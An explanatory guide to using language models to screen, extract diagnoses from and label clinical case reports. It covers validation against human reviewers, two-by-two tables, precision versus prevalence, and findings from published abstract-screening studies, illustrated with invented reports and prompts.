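# Using language models to screen and label clinical case reports, and checking them against human reviewers

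## Screening, extracting and labelling: the tasks and the terms

A clinical case report is a published account of one patient's symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and outcome. Researchers who want to study thousands of these reports now use large language models, AI systems that respond to text with text, to do most of the reading. The model decides which reports belong in a dataset, finds each patient's diagnosis and sorts the cases into categories. People then check a small sample of its decisions. If they mostly agree with the model, the researchers treat that agreement as evidence that the rest of the dataset, which nobody has checked, is sound too.

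### Case reports and hospital notes

Doctors write up a patient when they think colleagues will learn from the case. *How to choose the best journal for your case report* lists the usual contents as symptoms, signs, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, and notes that the format involves no statistical sampling. A collection of case reports is therefore not a representative sample of patients. *The value of case reports* (Santifort, Gutierrez-Quintana and colleagues, 2025), a collective opinion by veterinary neurologists, counts selection and reporting bias among the weaknesses of case reports, since both favour unusual patients and good results. Reports also vary in completeness. The CARE guidelines, a 13-item checklist discussed in *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, aim to make reports fuller and easier to compare, but they help only where a journal adopts them.

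Unlike a case report, a hospital note has to cover everything that is wrong with the patient, interesting or not, because staff write it for the people providing care. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems*, compared 167,000 patient summaries from published articles with the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records. The published summaries averaged 410 words and the discharge summaries 1,480. Patients in the published summaries were younger, with an average age of 43 against 59. More than 60% of the hospital patients had high blood pressure on record, while the most frequent condition in the published set, lung tumours, appeared in less than 4%. That gap arises partly because the patients differ and partly because authors leave out anything irrelevant to the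 disease they are writing about.

Case reports are probably easier for a language model than hospital notes, because a case report tends to build up to one named diagnosis. A good score on case reports is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on hospital notes.

### Why researchers collect them

The oldest reason for pooling case reports is that some diseases are rare. Santifort and colleagues argue that for some of these diseases, case reports may be the best evidence of how the illness appears and progresses. A doctor can learn little from one report, so researchers combine many. For *ZebraMap*, Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan (2025) gathered 36,131 case report articles on 1,727 rare diseases, or about 21 per disease.

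Drug regulators read the same literature to look for safety signals, meaning information on one or more adverse reactions that a medicine may have caused and that deserve a closer look. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Medical literature monitoring*, companies that sell a medicine in Europe must usually search medical journals for suspected adverse reactions to it, but the agency does the searching itself for some widely sold substances. The agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) reports that this service yielded more than 58,000 individual cases in ten years.

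The newest use of case reports is testing diagnostic AI. A case report describes a real patient and gives the diagnosis, so researchers can hide the diagnosis and see whether a model reaches it. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, started with 3,817 reports and kept 1,453 cases. They excluded anything published before July 2024 to lower the chance that the cases were in the training data of the models being tested. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) started with 75,434 reports, of which 36,020 passed the first round of filtering.

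### One report, three tasks

The following report is invented, and shorter than a real one.

> A 27-year-old woman had eight weeks of tiredness and an ache in her left arm when she lifted it. Her family doctor diagnosed rotator cuff tendinitis and prescribed physiotherapy, which did not help. On examination the pulse at her left wrist was faint, and her blood pressure was 35 mmHg lower in the left arm than in the right. Blood tests showed inflammation. CT angiography showed thickened walls and narrowing in the aortic arch and the left subclavian artery. We diagnosed Takayasu arteritis and started prednisolone. Six months later the ache had gone.

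Screening comes first. It means deciding whether a report meets the inclusion criteria, the conditions that researchers set for entry to the dataset. The criteria in this invented prompt loosely follow those of *RareAlert* (2026), a rare-disease study that required a history, a physical examination, a diagnostic evaluation and a diagnosis:

> Read the case report below. Include it only if it concerns a single patient, gives a history, examination findings and test results, and states a final diagnosis that those results support. Return JSON with two fields: decision (include or exclude) and reason.

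JSON is a plain-text format made of named fields. Researchers ask for it because a program has to file thousands of answers, and a program copes badly with free prose. For the woman with the aching arm, a correct answer would be:

```
{"decision": "include",
 "reason": "One patient; history, examination, tests and a supported diagnosis"}
```

The second task is extraction, which means copying or deriving a stated fact from the report. Here the fact is the final diagnosis:

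> Give the final diagnosis stated in this report. Ignore abandoned diagnoses, including those of earlier doctors, and do not make your own. If the report states no final diagnosis, return null.

```
{"final_diagnosis": "Takayasu arteritis"}
```

The instruction about abandoned diagnoses matters because the report contains two diagnoses, and the wrong one comes first.

Last, the model assigns a label, the category to which the case belongs. Suppose the researchers want to separate rare diseases from the rest, and use the entries in Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases, as their definition:

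> Below are a diagnosis and a list of Orphanet entries. Decide whether the diagnosis means the same disease as any entry. Return the label (rare or not rare) and the matching entry.

```
{"label": "rare", "matched_entry": "Takayasu arteritis"}
```

In this example the names match exactly, so a simple text search would be enough. If the authors had written "pulseless disease", an older name for the same illness, the model would have had to match the two names.

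In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran all three tasks on 429,103 cases, most of them published case reports and the rest hospital notes. Screening left 157,525 cases, which their procedure then labelled as rare (42,836) or not rare (114,689).

### What the human reviewers are for

Researchers measure how often the model is right by comparing its answers with a set of human decisions called the reference standard, which many papers call the ground truth. The quality of the reference standard varies a good deal. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range from codes already in patients' charts to the consensus of an expert panel.

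To check their own collection, Zhao and colleagues had two senior medical students mark where each patient's story began and ended in 500 articles. The students discussed any differences until they agreed. Settling disagreements this way, or by calling in a third person, is called adjudication. Each student scored about 97% against the settled version, and most of the errors were small differences over where a passage stopped. Even on this fairly mechanical task, a single careful reader would have been a slightly faulty standard.

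People can review every case in a small enough dataset. For *MedCaseAgent* (2026), at least two experts reviewed each of 632 cases and removed 30 whose condensed facts failed the check against the source report. Larger collections would take too long to review in full, so people review a sample. Physicians who checked cases for *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. At that pace, the 157,525 cases in RareLens would take between 26,000 and 53,000 hours, or 13 to 26 years for one physician working 2,000 hours a year. Those physicians had to answer several questions per case, and deciding only whether a case is rare may well be faster. But even at two minutes a case, the total would exceed 5,000 hours, not counting any review of the reports that screening rejected.

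Researchers usually need two separate sets of human-reviewed cases, a development sample and a test sample. They use the development sample to choose a configuration before the real run. The configuration includes the model version, the prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word) and anything else that can change the output. Researchers try a prompt, look at where the model and the reviewers disagree, reword the prompt and try again. After enough rounds, the prompt fits the quirks of those particular cases, so the model's score on them will overstate how well it performs on other cases. Researchers therefore use the test sample only after they have fixed the configuration.

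Chen and colleagues used 1,000 cases to develop their rare-disease labelling and another 1,000 to test it. *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, a study of French hospital notes, made a similar division with only 85 annotated documents. It used 22 for prompt examples and 21 to refine the method, and held back 42 for the final evaluation.

These papers use the word "test" in a second sense. Chen and colleagues also held out 31,505 cases to test an AI system that flags patients who may have a rare disease. Those cases measure how well the system spots rare disease, assuming the labels are correct. Only the 1,000-case test sample measures whether the labels themselves are correct.

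### Reading the two-by-two table

Suppose reviewers and a model have each labelled the same 1,000 case reports as rare or not rare. The numbers are invented.

| | Reviewers: rare | Reviewers: not rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: rare | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Model: not rare | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model and the reviewers agreed on 180 rare cases and 760 cases that were not rare. The model missed 20 rare cases and produced 40 false positives. Five measures can be calculated from these four counts, treating the reviewers' decisions as correct.

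| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are truly rare | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly rare cases that the model marks rare | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of truly not-rare cases that the model marks not rare | 760 / 800 | 95% |
| Precision | Share of cases marked rare that are truly rare | 180 / 220 | 82% |
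| Observed agreement | Share of cases on which model and reviewers give the same answer | 940 / 1,000 | 94% |

Observed agreement sounds best here but is the least informative of the last four figures, because it mixes rare cases with common ones and the common ones dominate. A model that always answered "not rare" would agree with these reviewers on 800 reports out of 1,000 while finding no rare disease. McKinney and colleagues give a starker example in which 5% of notes document a condition, so always answering "negative" earns 95% accuracy. One response to this problem is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance.

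Precision depends on prevalence. Suppose the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screens a collection in which only 50 of 1,000 reports concern a rare disease. It will find 45 of them and raise about 48 false alarms among the other 950. Precision drops from 82% to just under 50%, while observed agreement rises slightly to about 95%. Anyone applying a precision figure from one collection to another therefore needs to check first how common the category is in each.

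### Where the errors go

A dataset of 100,000 cases with the same mix and error rates would have 2,000 missed cases instead of 20 and 4,000 false alarms instead of 40. The harm a mistake does depends on the step at which it happens.

If the model wrongly excludes the report on the woman with Takayasu arteritis, people who later use the dataset will have no row to inspect and no reason to suspect a gap, and reviewers who sample only from the included cases will never see her case. One lost report may not matter, but if the model tends to reject a certain kind of report, such as brief ones from small clinics, the dataset loses the patients they describe. In drug-safety work, even a single lost report could be the one that described a new reaction. A wrongly included report stays in the dataset, where someone can find it, and the extraction step may expose it by returning null.

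An extraction error can make the final label wrong even when the labelling step works correctly. If the model wrongly extracts "rotator cuff tendinitis" from a report of a rare condition, the labelling step will correctly label that common complaint as not rare, but the label will be wrong for the case. A reviewer who sees only the extracted diagnosis and the label will not notice the error.

The wrong label stays in the dataset, and other systems learn from it. Chen and colleagues used their rare and not-rare labels to train a system that estimates the risk of a rare disease from a patient's first visit, then scored the system against labels from the same procedure. If the mislabelled woman's case were in the training data, it would be an example of a faint pulse and unequal blood pressures without a rare disease. If it were in the test data, a system that correctly flagged her as a likely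 rare case would be marked wrong.

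## Deciding which case reports to include

Suppose researchers want only case reports with "adequate clinical detail". One reviewer may expect a full set of blood results, while another accepts a history and a scan. When a model disagrees with a reviewer, the researchers can't tell whether it misread the report or applied a different standard for "adequate".

### Questions that a model and a reviewer can both answer

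Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by replacing the criterion with questions about what the report contains. Most of the examples below come from the invented report on the woman with Takayasu arteritis.

| Question | Counts as yes | Counts as no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report concern a single patient? | "A 27-year-old woman" | "Two sisters" |
| Does it give an examination finding? | "The pulse at her left wrist was faint" | "We examined her" |
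| Does it give a test result? | "Blood tests showed inflammation" | "We ordered blood tests" |
| Does it state a final diagnosis? | "We diagnosed Takayasu arteritis" | "The cause remains unclear" |

Some sentences will still be hard to assign to a column. "Examination was unremarkable" could report a finding or be a way of leaving one out. The researchers can write a rule for that sentence, but they will not foresee every such case. The model and the reviewers therefore also need the option of answering "uncertain", which sends the report to a person. Without that option, a model has to guess, and its guesses look the same as its well-founded answers. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, told their models to mark a study "unclear" when incomplete reporting left its eligibility in doubt.

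A model may also fail to return a decision. In *The Evolution of Data-Driven Management Zone Delineation*, a review of farming research, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned decisions on only 113 of 300 records because of content-safety filtering. Case reports describe overdoses, injuries and abuse, so they could plausibly trigger the same filters. A program that counts a missing decision as an exclusion would drop those reports without anyone noticing.

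For every exclusion, the model should also give a reason and the passage behind it. Here is an invented answer for a report that fails:

```
{"single_patient": "yes",
 "examination_finding": "uncertain",
 "test_result": "no",
 "final_diagnosis": "yes",
 "reason": "Names tests but gives no results",
 "passage": "We ordered blood tests and a chest X-ray."}
```

A reviewer can look up the supporting passage in seconds. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that stores the model's reasons, the exact position of each supporting passage, the model's name and settings, and the prompt version. Reading the reasons for many decisions together can also expose a flawed screening question. If a model has rejected hundreds of skin-disease reports for lacking a test result, the question is probably too strict for a field in which doctors often diagnose by looking.

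### One decision or one per criterion

The simplest approach is to list all the criteria in one prompt and ask for a single verdict. Guo (2024), in *Automated Paper Screening for Clinical Reviews Using Large Language Models*, told OpenAI's models to type only "included" or "excluded". Accuracy was 91% across 24,307 records, but the models found only 76% of the papers that human reviewers had included. When Guo asked for an explanation of one wrongful exclusion, the response was that the article met all the inclusion criteria and should be included. An explanation written after the decision is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

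Asking the model for a separate answer to each criterion makes errors easier to trace. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The model can answer each criterion and also give an overall verdict, but the verdict may contradict the answers. This is particularly likely if the verdict comes first, because the model cannot base it on answers it has not yet written. Alternatively, researchers can combine the answers by a fixed rule. That removes the contradictions, but one wrong "no" is then enough to exclude an eligible report.

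The risk of wrongly excluding an eligible report grows with the number of screening questions. If a model answers each question correctly for 98% of eligible reports, and its errors are unrelated, about 90% of those reports will pass five questions and only 82% will pass ten. Researchers can reduce these losses by dropping unnecessary questions, excluding reports automatically only on a clear "no", and having a person read the uncertain cases.

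### What happened on 119,695 abstracts

Most of the evidence on model screening comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Reviewers search the databases, read the title and abstract of every record and discard nearly all of them. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this step in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. They repeated the searches from the 23 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews known for strict methods. This gave them 119,695 records, of which only 271 were in the reviews' final lists of included studies.

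They developed their prompts on a much smaller and more balanced set of 800 records, made up of the 271 eligible ones and 23 rejected ones from each review. They began with a neutral prompt and then wrote four more, each urging the model more strongly to include a record when in doubt. A sixth prompt supplied only the title. For most of the models they kept the prompt with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, that was the one with the strongest push towards inclusion. Its results on the two sets were:

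| GPT-4o | Development set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 800 | 119,695 |
| Eligible records | 271 (34%) | 271 (0.23%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.911 | 0.904 |
| Specificity | 0.896 | 0.949 |
| Precision | 0.818 | 0.038 |

Precision fell sharply because the full set had about 441 ineligible records for every eligible one, compared with about two in the development set. GPT-4o rejected ineligible records more reliably on the full set, but it still wrongly included 5.1% of them, or more than 22 for each eligible record. In total, it correctly included 245 records and wrongly included about 6,130, for a precision of 3.8%.

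The general formula, with each quantity written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is:

```
precision =              sensitivity × prevalence
            -------------------------------------------------------
            sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)
```

When prevalence is close to zero, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless specificity is almost perfect. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a precision of 70% for a workflow with a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 92.5%. In that test, 931 of 6,093 papers (15%) were eligible. With the same error rates on Sanghera and colleagues' full set, precision would be below 3%, lower than GPT-4o's.

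A screen with low precision can still save a lot of reading. People would have had to read about 6,400 records instead of 119,695, though GPT-4o had wrongly excluded 26 eligible ones. The sensitivity figure is more doubtful. Sanghera and colleagues measured sensitivity on the same 271 eligible records they had used to choose the prompt, so the full set was not an independent test of how many eligible records the model misses. Reusing the records may have had only a small effect on the figure, since there were only six prompts to choose from.

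### Dividing the work between models and people

When a model screens papers alone, all its errors carry over into the dataset. *A decade of artificial intelligence research in ophthalmology* came close to this. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided on most papers, and human reviewers read only those it left undecided. When they checked 100 papers the model had included, they found two that did not belong. Wrongly excluded papers could be found only in their other check, which compared the model's decisions on 200 randomly chosen papers with those of two human reviewers.

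When a model screens records first and people read only the ones it keeps, they remove most of the false inclusions but don't catch eligible records the model excluded. In *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, Anthropic's Claude proposed excluding 663 of 687 records. Reviewers re-screened a random 66 of those and agreed with every exclusion. But if 22 of the 663 had been eligible, a sample of that size would still have missed all of them about one time in ten. People can also miss eligible records if they read only the top of a model's ranking. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 rank abstracts for several Cochrane reviews. It ranked some of the included studies low, and the researchers concluded that people still need to review every abstract.

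The model can instead act as a second reviewer, reading everything that a person reads. If a report is kept whenever either of them votes to include it, eligible reports are lost only when both reject them. Sanghera and colleagues cite earlier research in which one human screener found 87% of eligible records and two together found 97%. *Detecting false exclusions in single-reviewer literature screening by using AI tools* (2026) describes a plan to test whether AI tools can catch the records that a lone reviewer wrongly rejects. The person has to decide before seeing the model's answer, since it may otherwise influence their decision. This arrangement protects eligible reports well, but the person still has to read every report, so it will not help a team with 400,000 of them.

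Several models can also screen the same reports, with people settling the disagreements, but this doesn't catch errors that the models share. On the full set, GPT-4o missed 26 eligible records and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 48. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed about five of the same records, but Sanghera and colleagues' results for the pair imply that both missed 17. People would have settled roughly 4,900 disagreements and could have recovered up to 40 eligible records, but they would not have checked those 17. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two reviewers who err independently.

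The same study reports pairs of models that missed no eligible records. On the full set, all four such pairs included GPT-3.5, which on its own had found every eligible record by letting through 58% of the ineligible ones. The second model in each pair could only add records, so it did not improve on GPT-3.5's result.

### Newer models and the same trade-off

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers have since replaced every model in that study. Results published in 2026 cover a newer generation, which also has successors now. Shin and colleagues ran three models on 165 abstracts from an orthopaedic review, testing each model twice, three weeks apart. Human reviewers had passed 26 of the abstracts. The table shows the averages.

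| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.1% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 92.4% | 57.7% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 46.1% | 96.1% |

The model with the lowest accuracy found more of the 26 eligible papers than any other. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 14 of them, which would make it unsuitable as a first filter. GPT-5 was inconsistent, excluding 103 records in the first run and 126 in the second.

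These profiles do not seem to be fixed for each model. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro where high sensitivity matters and GPT-5 where false positives are the main concern, almost the reverse of what Shin and colleagues found. The two studies used different prompts and screened different literature, and either difference could change a model's threshold for inclusion. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a sensitivity figure from another project, even for the same model.

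In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5 in its automatic mode screened titles and abstracts with 98% accuracy but zero sensitivity, because it rejected everything the human reviewers kept. The team behind *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* plans to revise its prompt until the model agrees with human reviewers on at least 98% of a batch of 300 abstracts. A model could meet that target and still reject every relevant abstract, if few of the abstracts are relevant.

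### The physiotherapy study and CESAR

*Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract* (Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chatbots on 10,793 new records for a database of physiotherapy trials. Two trained people screened every record, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed on 90% of records, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48. They disagreed on 1,090 records, and the whole set had just 1,439 relevant ones, so the reference standard depended heavily on the third person.

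Kwok and colleagues gave each chatbot 4,000 previously screened records as examples. In the repeat test, two months after the first, ChatGPT found 88% of the relevant records with a precision of 44%, and Microsoft's Copilot found 87% with a precision of 48%. Their accuracy was 83% and 86% respectively, below the 87% they would have scored by labeling every record irrelevant. Copilot had found only 70% of the relevant records in the first test, and the researchers could not say whether a product update or ordinary variation explained the change.

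They estimate that screening with the chatbots took 37% of the time that people needed. Nearly all of that time was spent on human screening of the 4,000 examples, so a team without screened records would have to do that work first. A team that has them can also use them to train an older, smaller language model. One such model, based on BERT, reached a precision of 79% with a sensitivity of 86%. It took more technical work to set up than the chatbots, but it would have left people far fewer false alarms to read.

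All of these studies tested models on finished screening decisions. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR), by Gartlehner, describes a plan to test them while review teams are at work. The study will compare human-only, partly automated and fully automated abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction on 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the institutions he works for, bought a stake in the company behind Nested Knowledge in 2024. The team can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study, and it will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much the results vary.

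The CESAR team also defined failure in advance. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that researchers have not agreed on what counts as good enough, so the team based its limits partly on a survey of researchers' expectations. The team drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is below 95%. GPT-4o would have failed the second test on Sanghera and colleagues' records, since its interval ends at about 93%. Both chatbots in the physiotherapy study would also have failed it. Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

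### From trial abstracts to case reports

These percentages do not transfer directly to case reports. A trial's abstract usually gives the study design, the patients and the treatment, which is most of what a screener needs. Spiero, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews*, note that researchers have tested screening tools mainly on reviews of treatments, where abstracts tend to be well structured. The abstract of a case report may be only a few sentences long and is unlikely to show whether the full report describes the physical examination. Sanghera and colleagues left out 8,604 records that had no abstract. A case-report project that did the same could lose good reports.

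Screening case reports for clinical detail therefore requires the full text. In a test by Shin and colleagues, the same three models found between 80% and 100% of the eligible papers when they had the complete articles. This is somewhat encouraging, but the test covered only 26 papers, all of which human reviewers had already judged promising from their abstracts.

Eligible reports are also much more common in a case-report collection than eligible trials are in a database search. The screening model in RareLens, for example, accepted 37% of cases. The share that actually qualified may differ, but if it were similar, GPT-4o's error rates on the trial abstracts would give a precision of about 91%. False alarms would then be a minor problem. Missed reports would be a larger one, because a model that misses 9.6% of 150,000 eligible reports loses 14,400 of them.

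### The Eurorad filter

Some criteria concern what a report must leave out. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could diagnose patients from written descriptions in Eurorad, a library of radiology case reports. Many of the descriptions already contained the answer, so the researchers gave Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, each description with its correct diagnosis and asked whether the diagnosis "or any part of it" was "mentioned, discussed, or suggested". They removed the 2,894 cases the model flagged, out of 4,827, and tested 16 models on the remaining 1,933.

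The paper describes the removed cases as ones that explicitly stated the diagnosis, but the prompt was much broader. A good description of a scan often suggests the diagnosis without naming it, which is what a diagnostic test needs. The prompt's phrase "any part of it" is broader still. For example, one diagnosis in the collection was jugular foramen meningioma, a tumour at an opening in the base of the skull. Read literally, the instruction would rule out any description that mentioned the opening, and a radiologist could hardly describe the tumour without mentioning it.

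Kim and colleagues report no human check of this filter. They had radiologists review 140 of the tested models' diagnostic answers, and Llama-3-70B agreed with the radiologists on whether the answer was correct for 123 of them (88%). That check covers the model's later job of marking answers, which involves recognising that two names mean the same disease, and not the filter's job of deciding whether a description gives the disease away.

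Errors in the filter could have raised or lowered the test scores. Any description that still contained its diagnosis would have made the test too easy. If the filter removed fair but straightforward cases, the remaining set would be too hard, perhaps especially for Llama-3-70B, which was also one of the models tested. Radiologists could have estimated both kinds of error by reading random samples of the removed and kept cases. They would have had to search each description from scratch, because the prompt let the model answer only "mentioned" or "not mentioned", without marking uncertain cases or quoting a supporting passage.

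## Extracting diagnoses and sorting cases into categories

A report that passes screening may name several diseases when the researchers want only one. This invented report names five:

> A 61-year-old man with type 2 diabetes had five weeks of fever and back pain. He had surgery for prostate cancer nine years earlier. MRI showed inflammation in two vertebrae. We suspected lymphoma, but a biopsy showed no malignant cells, and we started treatment for spinal tuberculosis. Three weeks later, a culture grew *Brucella melitensis*. We revised the diagnosis to spinal brucellosis and changed his antibiotics. He recovered.

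### Finding the final diagnosis

A search for disease names would return all five, and only the last is right.

| Condition | Its place in the report |
|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Present, but does not explain the illness |
| Prostate cancer | Past |
| Lymphoma | Suspected, then excluded |
| Spinal tuberculosis | Treated, then abandoned |
| Spinal brucellosis | Final diagnosis |

Spinal tuberculosis is probably the easiest wrong diagnosis to extract, because the doctors believed it for three weeks and treated the patient for it. The correction is a single sentence near the end, so a program that truncates long reports to save money could remove it.

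Case-report authors mark these differences in many ways. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) gives a prompt for turning case reports into test questions for diagnostic models. The patient's description must not name any disease, so the prompt lists a dozen wordings to watch for, including "suspected", "consistent with", "to rule out" and "history of". The list is also useful for writing extraction prompts. Only two of the twelve, "diagnosed with" and "confirmed", normally introduce a settled diagnosis, and it may be an old one.

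Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2025) point out in *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* that a case's text may imply a diagnosis without stating it, or give none at all. They worked with 84 English and 86 Italian clinical cases in which people had already marked the clinical terms. For each case, a program listed the marked terms that followed a word beginning with "diagnos-", or all the marked terms if it found none. OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose from this list.

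A shortlist stops the model from inventing a disease, but the model can pick the right diagnosis only if it is on the list. In the earlier report on the woman with the aching arm, "diagnosed" comes before both rotator cuff tendinitis and Takayasu arteritis, so both would be listed. If the report had instead read "CT angiography confirmed Takayasu arteritis", only the tendinitis would have been listed. Ferrazzi and colleagues checked ten cases in each language and found no errors. That is encouraging, but a method that gets one case in ten wrong would still make no errors in a check of 20 cases about one time in eight.

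A prompt can deal with most of these problems directly:

> Give the final diagnosis of the illness this case report is about. Use the authors' latest conclusion. Leave out diagnoses they only suspected, excluded or abandoned, and illnesses from the patient's past. If several conditions together explain the illness, list them all. Put current conditions that do not explain it under other_conditions. Set status to "confirmed", "probable" or "no_diagnosis", following the authors' own wording. For "no_diagnosis", leave final_diagnoses empty. Do not work out a diagnosis yourself. Copy the sentence that supports your answer word for word.

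For the man with back pain, a correct answer would be:

```
{"status": "confirmed",
 "final_diagnoses": ["spinal brucellosis"],
 "other_conditions": ["type 2 diabetes"],
 "quote": "We revised the diagnosis to spinal brucellosis and changed his antibiotics."}
```

The "probable" status lets researchers decide later whether to keep cases whose authors did not fully settle on a diagnosis. The "no_diagnosis" status matters more, because without it a model has to name a diagnosis for every case. GPT-4o found no diagnosis in 9 of Ferrazzi and colleagues' English cases and 19 of the Italian ones.

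Some reports describe more than one patient. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, has the model find where each case begins, from a heading such as "Case 1:" or a change in the patient's age or sex, and ignore every case but the one in question. Its prompt also requires the model to use the report's exact words and to enter "Not documented" for anything the report leaves out.

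### Matching the diagnosis to a disease list

Authors use different names for the same disease, so researchers match each extracted diagnosis to an entry in a standard list before sorting the cases. *RareAlert* did this with the Orphanet catalogue in three steps.

The first step is an exact comparison of names, which matches "Takayasu arteritis" but not its older name, "pulseless disease".

The second step looks for entries with a similar meaning. An embedding model turns each name into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program can then measure how close two names are, usually with cosine similarity:

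```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "pulseless disease" is (3, 4), "Takayasu arteritis" is (4, 4) and "rotator cuff tendinitis" is (4, −3).

```
pulseless disease, Takayasu arteritis:
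   (3×4 + 4×4) / (5 × 5.66) = 0.99

pulseless disease, rotator cuff tendinitis:
   (3×4 + 4×(−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0
```

The program keeps the entries with the highest scores. If the right entry is not among them, the last step cannot recover it.

In the third step, a language model decides whether any of these candidates is the same disease as the diagnosis. *RareAlert* used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave it the diagnosis, the candidates and their similarity scores. The decision needs a model because two names can be very similar without meaning the same disease. For example, a patient might have acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, caused by a gallstone. The closest entry might be primary sclerosing cholangitis, a rare disease that slowly scars the same ducts. Both names contain "cholangitis", but a model that accepted the match would mislabel a common emergency as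 a rare disease.

An invented prompt for this step could read:

> Below are a diagnosis and a list of candidate diseases. Return the candidate that names the same disease, or a broader disease of which the diagnosis is one type. If every candidate is narrower than the diagnosis or merely related to it, return "none".

```
{"diagnosis": "pulseless disease", "match": "Takayasu arteritis"}
{"diagnosis": "acute cholangitis", "match": "none"}
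```

The rule about broader and narrower names works for sorting cases into rare and not rare. One type of a rare disease cannot be more common than the disease itself, so a diagnosis that matches a broader entry is also rare. A match to a narrower entry doesn't show that the diagnosis is rare. For example, most patients with cholangitis do not have the sclerosing kind. Counting patients with each exact disease would require a stricter rule.

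*Mind the Rarities* includes a prompt for a similar task, judging whether a model's diagnosis matches the correct one. The prompt instructs the judging model to accept harmless differences in wording. This helps with pulseless disease but could cause errors with cholangitis, so it is worth giving the model an example of each.

Researchers also have to decide what to do when nothing matches. *RareAlert* labelled every unmatched case as not rare, so a rare disease under an unusual name would be mislabelled if the second step missed it. When *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) scored models' diagnoses, it sent the names to an online matching service and excluded any that the service could not match. If many of the excluded names were wrong answers, excluding them would make the models look better than they were. Giving these cases a third label, "unmatched",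 and sending them to a person would avoid both problems.

A language model asked directly for an Orphanet code, without the matching step, may invent one. Wu, Sun and Cross (2025) tested this in *RDMA*, using hospital notes and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They scored the model by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one figure from 0 to 1. It scored 0.228 for finding mentions of rare diseases and 0.002 for giving their codes, because many of the codes it produced did not exist. Supplying it with similar catalogue entries raised the second score only to 0.030. With those entries, the model found more of the diseases that were present but also reported many that were not, and its precision on mentions fell from 14% to under 5%. A list of plausible candidates seems to encourage matches, which is a good reason to make "none" an explicit choice.

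People make matching errors too. Annotators of an earlier set of hospital notes misread "NPH" as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, in patients who were taking NPH insulin. When a person corrected the labels on 117 of those notes, the number of different rare diseases fell from 192 to 120. Case reports contain fewer unexplained abbreviations, so misreadings like this should be less common in them.

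### Checks that a program can make

A program can catch some errors before anyone reads the answers. It can reject an answer if the label is not on the permitted list or the quotation does not appear in the report. It can then return the answer to the model, explain the problem, and ask for another.

Some answers will still be missing at the end, and the reason should go on record:

| Code | Meaning |
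|---|---|
| not_mentioned | The model found no answer in the report |
| no_match | The report gives an answer, but no permitted label fits |
| failed | The model produced no valid answer after several attempts |

If all three are left blank, a user of the dataset may mistake a software failure for a fact about the patient. None of them means "no". For example, a report that does not mention chemotherapy is different from one that says the patient had none.

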